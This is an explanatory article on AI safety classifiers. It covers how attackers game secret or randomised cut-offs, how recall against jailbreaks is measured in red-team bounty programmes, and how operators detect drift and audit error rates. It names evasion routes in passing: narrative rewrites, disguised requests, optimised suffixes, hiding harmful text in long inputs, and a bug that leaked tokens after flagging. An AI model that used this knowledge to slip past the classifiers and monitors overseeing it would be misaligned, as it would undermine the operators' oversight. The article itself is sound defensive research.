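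The false-positive rate can rise sharply when users slightly misjudge the cut-off. Suppose the operator in the worked example sets a cut-off of 1.09 and expects harmless users to adjust, but they believe it is 1.10. Everyone who adjusts stops at 1.10, and the system flags them all. An error of 0.01 therefore raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 13.8%. If users instead believe the cut-off is 1.08, they adjust slightly more than necessary and pass, except for a few who wrongly conclude that adjusting isn't worth it.

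Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a classifier secret raises its error rate whenever the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the error rate under openness. In a simulation with normally distributed data, secrecy still added about 30 percentage points of error after users had seen enough examples to estimate the rule almost perfectly. On loan applications from the lending site Prosper, it added about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions and about 4 when they had seen 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were wrongly refused because of secrecy. One applicant in the case studies would have got a loan on her true details, but she changed her application because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she was refused too.

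These results carry over to safety classifiers only if honest users also have to game the classifier. In the model, secrecy changes outcomes only for people who would pass under an open rule but fail under a secret one. Among loan applicants, these include many who deserved the loan. If a chatbot's harmless users never adjust their messages, secrecy changes outcomes only for attackers who misjudge the cut-off, so it can only help the operator at that cut-off. Ghalme and colleagues also find cases in which the price of opacity is negative, meaning that secrecy reduces the classifier's error.

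The case for keeping a safety classifier's exact cut-off private is therefore stronger than their title result suggests. But secrecy helps only until attackers have learned enough from refusals, and the operator can't see how much they have learned. A recall figure that depends on secrecy should be reported with the date it was measured.

### Does it help to randomise?

An operator can also publish a rule that leaves some decisions to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) describes a population in which half the people are unqualified but can pass as qualified. Pretending involves a loss of 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. Any fixed rule ends up treating everyone alike, so it is right about only half the population. If the operator accepts everyone who looks qualified and half of those who don't, an unqualified person gains exactly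 0.5 by pretending, which only offsets the loss. Nobody then has a reason to pretend, and accuracy rises to 75%.

The same idea works well in the running example. Suppose again that it is worth an attacker's effort to lower a score by up to two points to avoid a flag, and that harmless users don't adapt. The operator draws the cut-off for each item at random between 2.09 and 4.09. Lowering a score by one point now reduces the chance of a flag by at most 0.5, which is worth no more to the attacker than the effort it takes.

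| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3.09 | 24% | 0.1% |
| Fixed at 1.09 | 90% | 13.8% |
| Random between 2.09 and 4.09 | 86% | 0.3% |

Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of assumptions about the effort needed to change, the chance of acceptance under the most efficient rule rises so gradually that nobody has a reason to change. Efficiency here counts both accuracy and the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. When changing takes less effort, the rise has to be more gradual, which makes the rule less accurate.

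Braverman and Garg also prove that an operator will be tempted to abandon the random rule. Once attackers have stopped adapting, a fixed cut-off of 3.09 would catch 90% of harmful items and flag only 0.1% of harmless ones, better than the random rule on both counts. But if the operator switches to it, the attackers start adapting again. Randomisation therefore works only for an operator who can credibly commit to it, and some laws may forbid it, since two people with identical features can get different outcomes. Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to commit to seeing less information. In some of their examples, deliberately adding noise to the information makes a fixed rule both more accurate and fairer between groups.

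Random cut-offs raise two further difficulties for chatbots. First, the model assumes one attempt per item. If the system draws a new cut-off every time, an item with a 50% chance of being flagged has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the draw would have to stay fixed for each user or request. Second, the rule works badly if the operator underestimates how far attackers can lower an item's score. If they can lower it by three points instead of two, they will bring any item that starts between 2.09 and 5.09 down to 2.09, where the system never flags anything. About three-quarters of harmful items start in that range, so recall falls from 86% to 24%, whereas the fixed cut-off of 1.09 would still catch 61%. An operator who is unsure how far attackers can lower scores should spread the random cut-offs more widely or not randomise at all.

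### Who pays for a stricter cut-off

Milli and colleagues measure the social burden of a rule, the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to incur to get it. They prove that if an operator makes a rule more accurate by accounting for gaming, the social burden must rise. In the worked example, with a cost of 1 per point, lowering the cut-off from 3.09 to 1.09 raises the average burden on a harmless item about 250-fold, from 0.0003 to 0.07. At a cut-off of 2.09, the burden is 0.007.

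The burden also falls unevenly, because some groups' legitimate activity looks more suspicious and some groups find it harder to adapt. Milli and colleagues show that in either case, under mild conditions, a stricter rule widens the gap in burden between groups. They illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so raising the minimum score to guard against gaming would increase the burden more for black borrowers.

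Security researchers could be in a similar position with a safety classifier. The chosen Gemini probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Suppose that, in the worked example, researchers' harmless items score one point higher on average than other people's. A cut-off of 3.09 then flags 1.8% of the researchers' harmless items and 0.1% of everyone else's. Lowering the cut-off to 1.09 raises those rates to 46% and 14%.

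Braverman and Garg reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that groups who find it hard to change can be better off, but they assume that each group gets its own rule. If gaming is hard for a group, its members rarely do it, so the operator can be less defensive with them. Under a shared rule, the same people face defences meant for everyone else's gaming. Most safety classifiers apply one cut-off to all users, which is the situation Milli and colleagues describe. An operator who verifies security researchers and gives them a separate cut-off can avoid some of the unfairness, provided that attackers can't easily pass the verification.

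The social burden includes only the effort and expense imposed on honest users. That is a reasonable focus for lending, where a bank bears much of the loss from a bad loan. But when a safety classifier misses a request for help with a weapon, the victims may be people who have never used the system. Milli and colleagues want operators to weigh strictness against its burden, and suggest that many should settle somewhere between ignoring gaming and guarding against it fully.

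Against attackers who can lower their scores by two points, moving the cut-off from 3.09 to 1.09 stops about 660 more harmful items a day. If honest users don't adapt, it also flags about 137,000 more harmless items a day, or roughly 200 false alarms for each extra harmful item caught. An operator could defend this ratio for requests about biological weapons, especially if a flag leads only to a second check, but would find it very hard to defend for insults.

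## How recall against attackers is measured, and how fast it falls

An operator can estimate a false-positive rate by sampling harmless traffic, but has no comparable population of attacks to sample for estimating recall. The attacks that matter are the ones people will send once they have learned what gets through, and a test set can contain only attacks that somebody already knows about. Production logs don't reliably supply the missing attacks, because an attack that passed unnoticed looks like harmless traffic.

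Even for known attacks, recall depends on what the operator counts. If an attacker sends ten versions of a request and the system blocks nine, recall is 90% per message, but the attacker still gets the answer. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers had sent to their early prototype. With the classifiers on, 0.5% of the prompts obtained harmful detail, but that doesn't mean recall was 99.5%, because most would have failed anyway. Without the classifiers, about 14% succeeded. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful detail for only 16%, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, the classifiers let through about one in 28.

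Replaying old attacks also overstates a new system's recall. An improved version of the classifiers let through fewer of the red-teamers' prompts than the prototype had, while refusing about 1.7% of traffic instead of 44%. Sharma and colleagues caution that the red-teamers had aimed those prompts at the prototype and never tried to beat the improved version.

Because the total number of attacks is unknown, researchers use three partial substitutes for overall recall: recall on attacks that appeared after training, recall for each family of attacks, and the effort needed to find an attack the classifier misses.

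### Recall on later attacks

Malware researchers met this problem earlier. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that many tests of Android malware detectors mixed old and new programs, so a detector could be trained on samples newer than those it was tested on. Detectors trained only on older programs did worse on newer ones, and their performance declined over time.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a data set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the next nine. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They call this concept drift, but by the usual definitions it is covariate shift, because they assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes.

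Nobody had recorded how often people used each jailbreak in 2023, so Piet and colleagues reconstructed it. They took 76 reusable jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where visitors voted on which ones worked. For each day they drew ten, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals, and combined each with a harmful request, which produced 3,000 prompts. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forums.

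The 3,000 prompts use only 76 ways of getting past a model, so they provide less evidence about new attacks than their number suggests. With about 300 prompts per month, a 5.5% miss rate would be 16 or 17 prompts, and one popular jailbreak could account for all of them. The 0.1% false-positive rate also depends on fewer than 20 harmless queries. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse, but the speed of the decline is uncertain.

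### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labeling each week's prompts by hand for retraining is expensive, so Piet and colleagues used the detector's own labels. Each week, they ran the current detector on the new prompts, added its decisions to the training data as if they were all correct, and trained a new detector on everything collected so far. Over the whole test period, this cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which matched retraining on human labels.

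Self-training worked because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones. If the detector flags a new jailbreak, even with low confidence, the next version learns to detect it reliably. But a jailbreak that the detector misses is labelled harmless in the training data, so retraining can entrench the error. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1% and shows how much the method depends on a good initial detector.

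| Human labels at the start | Later retraining | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% |
| One month | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels, most uncertain half of the data | 97.8% |
| One week | None | 98.0% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.5% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 96.7% |

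Self-training did no better than leaving the detector alone when it used a week of human labels, or when it used only the prompts the detector was least sure about. It may have done slightly worse, but the unchanged detector's recall is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't design jailbreaks to evade it. They also leave out attacks spread over several messages, attacks written for a single request, and attacks that a program generates by optimisation. People wrote the jailbreaks in this data set to beat the chatbots of 2023, and both are now almost three years old. The results therefore show drift when nobody is trying to evade the detector, and deliberate evasion would probably raise the miss rate faster.

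### Recall by attack family

An operator who reports recall for each attack family doesn't have to guess how often attackers, who can choose among the families, will use each one. A detector that catches 99% of attacks from nine families and 10% from a tenth has an average recall of 90%, but its recall drops to 10% if all attackers switch to the tenth. The Gemini probe that missed 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives had this kind of weakness.

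The self-trained detector's recall fell even further. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated attack methods that were missing from their data. It caught 9% of the prompts from one method and 12% from the other, compared with more than 99% of the jailbreaks in the main data set. Weekly retraining had helped the detector keep up with gradual change but had not prepared it for a new kind of attack.

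They also built a detector that examines what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the detector swaps the harmful request in the prompt for ten others and sends the new prompts to a small language model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 40% of one kind of automated attack and 59% of the other. On the main data, it caught 96% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because it can run only after a chatbot has given a harmful reply, it is better suited to finding new attacks for people to study than to blocking them.

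A developer can also imitate new attack families by holding some known ones back from training, though this can't test methods that nobody has thought of yet. Sharma and colleagues collected 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from their training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. The guarded model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. The researchers had already removed prompts that failed against a model without safety training, so attacks that were bound to fail did not inflate this result, unlike in the rerun of red-team prompts.

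### The effort needed to find a failure

A third approach is to pay people to break the system and record how much work it takes. Anthropic tests for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice would need detailed answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so a method that works only once is much less useful.

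Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 that about 183 people had actively tried to break the prototype. Their goal was to make it answer ten questions, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a report. They spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and their own estimates. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. If every hour had the same chance of success, the true rate would be below about one success in 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence.

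That result applies only to the prototype, which refused too much traffic to be practical. Sharma and colleagues tested the more usable version with automated attacks instead. In a later summary, Anthropic says a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers did find one universal jailbreak. The summary and the paper may describe different rounds of testing.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported tests of four systems. The previous-generation system has separate classifiers for prompts and replies, while the exchange classifier evaluates each reply together with its prompt. The two-stage cascade uses a small exchange classifier to select conversations for a larger one to check. The production system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe, then combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier.

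Red-teamers had eight questions, and an attack counted as a serious failure if it got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives the number of serious failures and their rate per thousand queries. The intervals assume that the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

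| System | Serious failures | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Each interval is the range of expected failure counts that could plausibly have produced the observed count, divided by the number of queries. For 13 failures, the range is 6.9 to 22.2. For one failure, it is 0.025 to 5.6, which is why the production system's interval is so wide.

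The data suggest that the production system is more robust than the last generation, but they do not establish it. Its estimated rate is about a quarter of the last generation's, but the two intervals overlap. Intervals can overlap even when the rates differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. The production system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries, so if both were equally robust, the chance that it would have no more than one of the 14 failures is about 15%. The data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than a hundredth of the last generation's to about 1.8 times as high.

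The evidence is a little stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight failures in 993,000 queries. If the failure rate had not changed, the previous generation would have had at least 13 of the 21 failures about 4.5% of the time. This supports reading the prompt and reply together, although it treats three different systems as one. The production system alone would need about 1.6 million queries at its observed failure rate before its interval stopped overlapping with the previous generation's.

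All the intervals are probably too narrow, because failures are not independent. One person can send thousands of variations on an idea, and several reports can describe the same weakness. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that many of the universal jailbreaks it has found exploit overlapping weaknesses.

### Differences between the four tests

Cunningham and colleagues did not set all the cut-offs in the same way, and the systems protected different models.

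| System | Cut-off | Protected model | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Refuses 0.1% of WildChat | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Refuses 0.1% of WildChat | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone flags 0.1% of WildChat; first stage flags most internal red-team examples | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Production system | No WildChat rate given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

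The cascade refuses a conversation only if both stages flag it, so it can refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat. The production system refused more production traffic than the cascade did, and a stricter cut-off may explain part of its lower failure rate. This comparison of refusal rates is rough because the production system's figure comes from a month in which it scored real traffic without blocking anything, while the other figures come from the first week after each system's deployment.

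Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of protected model barely affected the comparison between the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, because earlier tests showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But the model also determines how useful a successful attack is. Two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. A model less impaired by the disguise would give more detailed answers, and the same attack might then count as a serious failure.

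For the cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the previous ones, with their marking schemes, for practice. In the prototype's bounty programme, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but only four did for the hardest. Because difficulty can differ this much between questions, replacing half of them could change the failure rate even if the classifiers stayed the same.

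The top reward rose to $35,000, and attacks that answered fewer questions earned less than before. Better preparation and larger prizes should produce more failures, so the newer systems may be more robust than they look from their failure counts. Lower rewards for partial success could lower those counts, because someone whose attack answers six questions has less reason to report it.

Rewards also affect what red-teamers try. In the prototype's programme, an answer earned money if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Many of the best reports succeeded by making the question sound harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the weakest part of their system was the scoring of answers, not the classifiers. Some of the recorded failures would have given a real attacker little help. Red-teamers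 who stopped once they had earned the reward might also have found something worse if they had continued.

### Hours, queries and who is looking

Different measures of effort can rank systems differently. The exchange classifier and the cascade had almost the same failure rate per query. But serious failures took less time to find in the cascade, 33 hours on average, than in the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's only jailbreak that answered all eight questions took 100 hours.

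Discovery times count only the hours of people who succeeded. The production system's one serious failure took 30 hours to find, but red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on that system in total. If 58 people each work for 30 hours and one succeeds, the discovery time is 30 hours, but the effort per failure is 1,740 hours. Effort per failure is a better guide to how often attackers in general will succeed. The production system's figure is still very uncertain, since the Poisson interval allows for one failure in as little as 310 hours.

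Queries are an even less reliable unit of effort. A program can send thousands of nearly identical prompts, which lowers the failure rate per query without making the system safer. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, because other users might have been using their free access for something other than red-teaming.

The result also depends on the attackers' skill and access. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got past the cascade on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic also gave testers from the American and British governments direct access to its classifiers' scores, which ordinary users never see. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards. A figure such as "no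 universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" therefore needs a description of who spent the hours and what they could see.

### From reported failures to actual risk

A bounty programme reveals only the failures that people choose to report. By February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and its programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Someone who wanted to misuse the model might pay more. According to its risk report, Anthropic therefore looks for black markets in jailbreaks. It would treat evidence that jailbreaks are worth more there than the bounty as a sign that the programme may not be working.

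According to the same report, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these classifiers. The bounty programme and outside testers had found private ones, and the company had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It had also searched private forums and found none, but it acknowledges that it may not have gained access to the right forums.

Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. This measure depends on both how often jailbreaks appear and how long they take to fix. If a jailbreak became public every 50 days and took five days to fix, one would be available 10% of the time. On those days, recall against people who used it would be close to zero, whatever the system had scored in testing.

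Failures also differ in severity, and Anthropic says developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing it. After the launch of Fable 5, someone reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This could count as a serious failure if severity is measured by how much detail the answer contains, but it would count for little if severity is measured by what attackers gained. Anthropic was judging its own product here, which is one reason an agreed framework would help.

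Some failures are unrelated to the classifier's scores. One apparent universal jailbreak in the prototype's programme relied on a bug that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

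Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a language model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero at every possible cut-off for those eleven months, and red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed this.

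## Detecting that a cut-off has slipped

A daily count of flags on each platform would reveal a classifier that has stopped running. It is much less useful for detecting a cut-off that has drifted, because different problems can change the count in the same way. In the running example, the system flags 1,899 of a million items a day. The table shows three changes that would each raise this to about 2,800.

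| Change | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 999 | 100 | 47% |
| Harmful items double | 1,800 | 998 | 200 | 64% |
| 5% of harmless items score one point higher | 900 | about 1,860 | 100 | 33% |
| A new release adds 0.19 to every score | 929 | about 1,860 | 71 | 33% |

An increase in harmful traffic calls for more reviewers, while more unusual harmless traffic or a changed classifier calls for a new cut-off. An operator can check whether the classifier has changed by rescoring a saved set of items, which should get the same scores as before. Someone has to read some of the flagged items to tell whether harmful traffic has increased or harmless traffic has become more unusual.

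Successful evasion may barely change the number of flags. Suppose a new jailbreak brings 1,000 more harmful items a day that score like ordinary harmless ones, and the system flags one of them. Recall falls from 90% to 45%, but the daily number of flags rises only from 1,899 to 1,900, and chance alone typically moves it by about 40 from day to day. If the existing attackers also adopt the jailbreak, the number of flags falls, as it would if the classifier had deterred them.

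### Comparing score distributions

The scores themselves contain more information than the count of flags. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored them with a sliding-window Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which works as follows:

1. Save a reference set of scores from a period when the system was working as intended.
2. Keep a window of the most recent scores, such as the last 100, and drop the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
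3. For every possible score, calculate what share of the reference scores are at or below it, and do the same for the window.
4. Find the largest difference between the two shares, which is the KS statistic.
5. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a chosen limit.

For example, if 90% of the reference scores and 60% of the recent scores are at or below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.3.

The KS test weights the whole range of scores equally, whereas the false-positive rate at a cut-off of 3.09 depends on the top 0.1% of harmless scores. With a million scores in each set, a standard test at the 5% level detects a change when the difference is at least about 0.0019. The new release that adds 0.19 to every score produces a difference of 0.076, and the stranger harmless traffic produces one of 0.019, so the test would easily detect both. Doubling the harmful items produces a difference of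 only 0.001, which the test would probably miss even though the number of flags rises by 47%. An operator therefore needs to monitor both the number of flags and the scores.

### Why repeated tests need a different guarantee

A standard test with a 5% chance of a false alarm per run has a 79% chance of raising at least one within 30 days if the operator runs it daily on fresh data.

Repeated checks cause the same problem when the data accumulate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated data with a known average and calculated a lower bound on that average that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they checked it once at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it after each new observation, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

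One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among all future tests, giving later tests smaller shares. Under one such scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, an overall limit of 5% leaves about 0.003% for the thirtieth test. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate within its limit but makes real changes much harder to detect.

Tests based on betting lose less power. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that each new item will have an unusually high score. The test gives each item a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference scores at least as high as its own. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a bet that multiplies the gambler's money by:

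1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, and the gambler must choose it before seeing p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While nothing has changed, the gambler's expected money after each bet equals the money before it. A process with this property is a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. If a gambler starting with 1 unit had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, stopping there would be profitable on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. If traffic changed so that every new item scored in the top half of the reference scores, the bet on high scores would reach 20 units after an average of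 about 15 items.

The guarantee holds only if the bet is fair when nothing has changed. Leong used a different betting test, based on the average score, which is fair only if the operator knows the true average. In simulations with a 5% limit on false alarms, the rate was at most 0.8% when the average was known and up to 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores.

The betting test was also somewhat slower, taking 35.7 items on average to detect a change, compared with 27.5 for the KS test, when Leong gave both the same 500 reference scores. But Leong set the KS test's limit by simulation, so its false-alarm rate applies only to streams of about the length tested.

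### A trial on safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment used four classifiers: two small models based on DeBERTa, and two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five altered collections. The collections were paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), long texts containing a harmful passage, public jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with an optimised suffix. Leong ran each combination of classifier and collection with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

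To set the alarm limit for each classifier, Leong ran the test on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values. A detection counted as confirmed if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts triggered none. The monitor met both conditions in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). Every altered stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of an alarm before the change, an alarm on the harmless stream, or both.

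The average delay was about 40 items with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one. It varied considerably between classifiers and kinds of change, as the averages over both windows show:

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long text | Jailbreaks | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation (also DeBERTa) | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
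| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

On Llama Guard, the monitor was about three times as fast with suffixes as with Singlish, so an operator who had tested it only with suffixes would have overestimated its speed on Singlish.

The test was also much easier than real monitoring because the streams changed in one step from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a smaller, steady share of altered items, the KS test detected the change at least 80% of the time only once that share reached 20%. CUSUM and EWMA, two methods that accumulate small deviations, reached the same detection rate at 4% but took over 900 items. In the running example, harmful items make up only 0.1% of traffic.

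An alarm also shows only that the scores have changed, not that the classifier has become less accurate. One unintended example comes from the long texts, which the software cut to 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts, so the classifiers mostly scored harmless text. The monitor still made a confirmed detection in 89% of those runs.

For the DeBERTa classifier, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong replaced the uniform prompts with a varied, harmless mixture that included general conversations, code and creative writing. Using the mixture to set a new limit lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong did not repeat this experiment on the other three classifiers.

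The work is a single-author preprint. The harmless streams used to set the limits overlapped with those used to measure false alarms. Leong later found two coding errors and repeated all 800 runs, but the detection rate changed only from 86.6% to 86.8%.

### Auditing precision and recall

To find out whether the error rates have changed, people must label some items. Precision is fairly easy to check, because the operator already has a list of flagged items. In the running example, labelling a random sample of 400 flagged items estimates precision to within about five percentage points. At five minutes each, that takes 33 hours.

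Measuring recall takes far more work. The system misses 100 harmful items among 998,101 unflagged ones, or about 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items would contain one miss on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. By the formula that Berlin uses for false positives, the operator needs a sample with about 64 misses to estimate their number to within 25%. The operator would have to label about 640,000 items to find that many, which would take 53,000 hours.

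Stratified sampling reduces the work by dividing the unflagged items into score bands and sampling some bands more heavily. In the running example, most misses lie just below the cut-off:

| Score | Unflagged items a day | Misses | Misses per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3.09 | about 21,800 | 91 | 42 |
| 1 to 2 | about 135,800 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Below 1 | about 840,500 | fewer than 1 | under 0.01 |

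The operator estimates the total by scaling up each band separately:

estimated misses = Σ Nₕ × (mₕ / nₕ)

where Nₕ is the number of items in band h, nₕ is the number labelled and mₕ is the number of misses found. In the top band, about 1 item in 240 is a miss, so estimating that band's misses to within 25% takes about 15,000 labels, spread over several weeks of traffic.

Misses in the lower bands remain hard to estimate. Suppose the operator also labels 10,000 items that scored below 2 and, as is likely, finds no misses. The operator can then conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 items in those bands are harmful, which still allows up to 290 misses a day. Even if the operator knew the top band's 91 misses exactly, recall could be anywhere between 70% and 91%. Stratified sampling reduces the labeling needed to count near misses, but it helps much less in finding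 the most successful evasions, because items from an attacker who has learned to produce low scores would be in the lower bands.

### Using machine labels without trusting them

A language model can label far more items than people can, but its mistakes would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference corrects for them with a small sample that people have labelled too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. For a rate, such as the share of items that are harmful, the estimate is:

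λ × (average machine label on the large sample) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on the small sample

Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1, it is the model's own estimate corrected for the model's average error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as human labels alone.

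Suppose a model labels every item in the band just below the cut-off, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 0.42% of the items are misses, the model disagrees with the human labels on about 0.14% of all items in the band. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from these disagreements, so the number of human labels needed falls from 15,000 to about 5,000.

If the model's false-positive rate were 0.5% instead, disagreements would outnumber misses, and the operator would need about 20,000 human labels with λ = 1, more than without the model. Reducing λ to 0.43 would lower that to about 9,000. The model therefore still helps, but only if the operator chooses λ well.

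These methods assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 90% and 1 in 10,000 unflagged items is harmful. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless items as harmful, a random audit of unflagged items will count about ten harmless items as misses for every real miss, and the estimated recall will be 45%. A second reviewer can check every item the first marks as harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

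The choice of items can also cause bias. For example, user appeals contain no information about misses, and they don't give a reliable false-positive rate because many people never appeal.

Late labels delay detection. If recall in the running example falls from 90% to 50% and labels take two weeks to arrive, 5,600 more harmful items get through before there is any evidence of the drop. If reviewers take longer over difficult cases, the earliest labels will come mainly from easy ones and may make the classifier look better than it is.

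### Tracking an error rate over time

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that raises an alarm only when errors have increased by more than the operator is willing to accept. It estimates the model's risk, meaning its average loss per item, where the loss might be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The monitor calculates an upper confidence bound on the risk from labelled data collected before deployment. It then updates a lower bound on the current risk as labels arrive, individually or in batches. The alarm rule is:

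lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every label and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

In a test, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred images of handwritten digits, shifted them or drew zigzags across them. Only the shifts consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten percentage points. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm for all three.

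The overall error rate would be a poor choice of risk for a safety classifier because harmful items are so rare. If recall in the running example falls from 90% to 50%, the overall error rate rises only from 0.11% to 0.15%. The operator should instead track the miss rate among harmful items, which again requires finding enough harmful items.

When traffic may keep changing, the monitor tracks the average risk since it started, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the miss rate has been 10% for 100 days, the upper bound on the original rate is 12.5%, and the tolerance is five percentage points. If the miss rate then jumps to 50%, the average takes 24 days to pass the 17.5% limit, even if the operator labels every item. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative that starts a new test at every step. It detects recent changes sooner, but it guarantees only a minimum average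 time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a method whose expected detection delay gets shorter as the increase in average loss gets larger.

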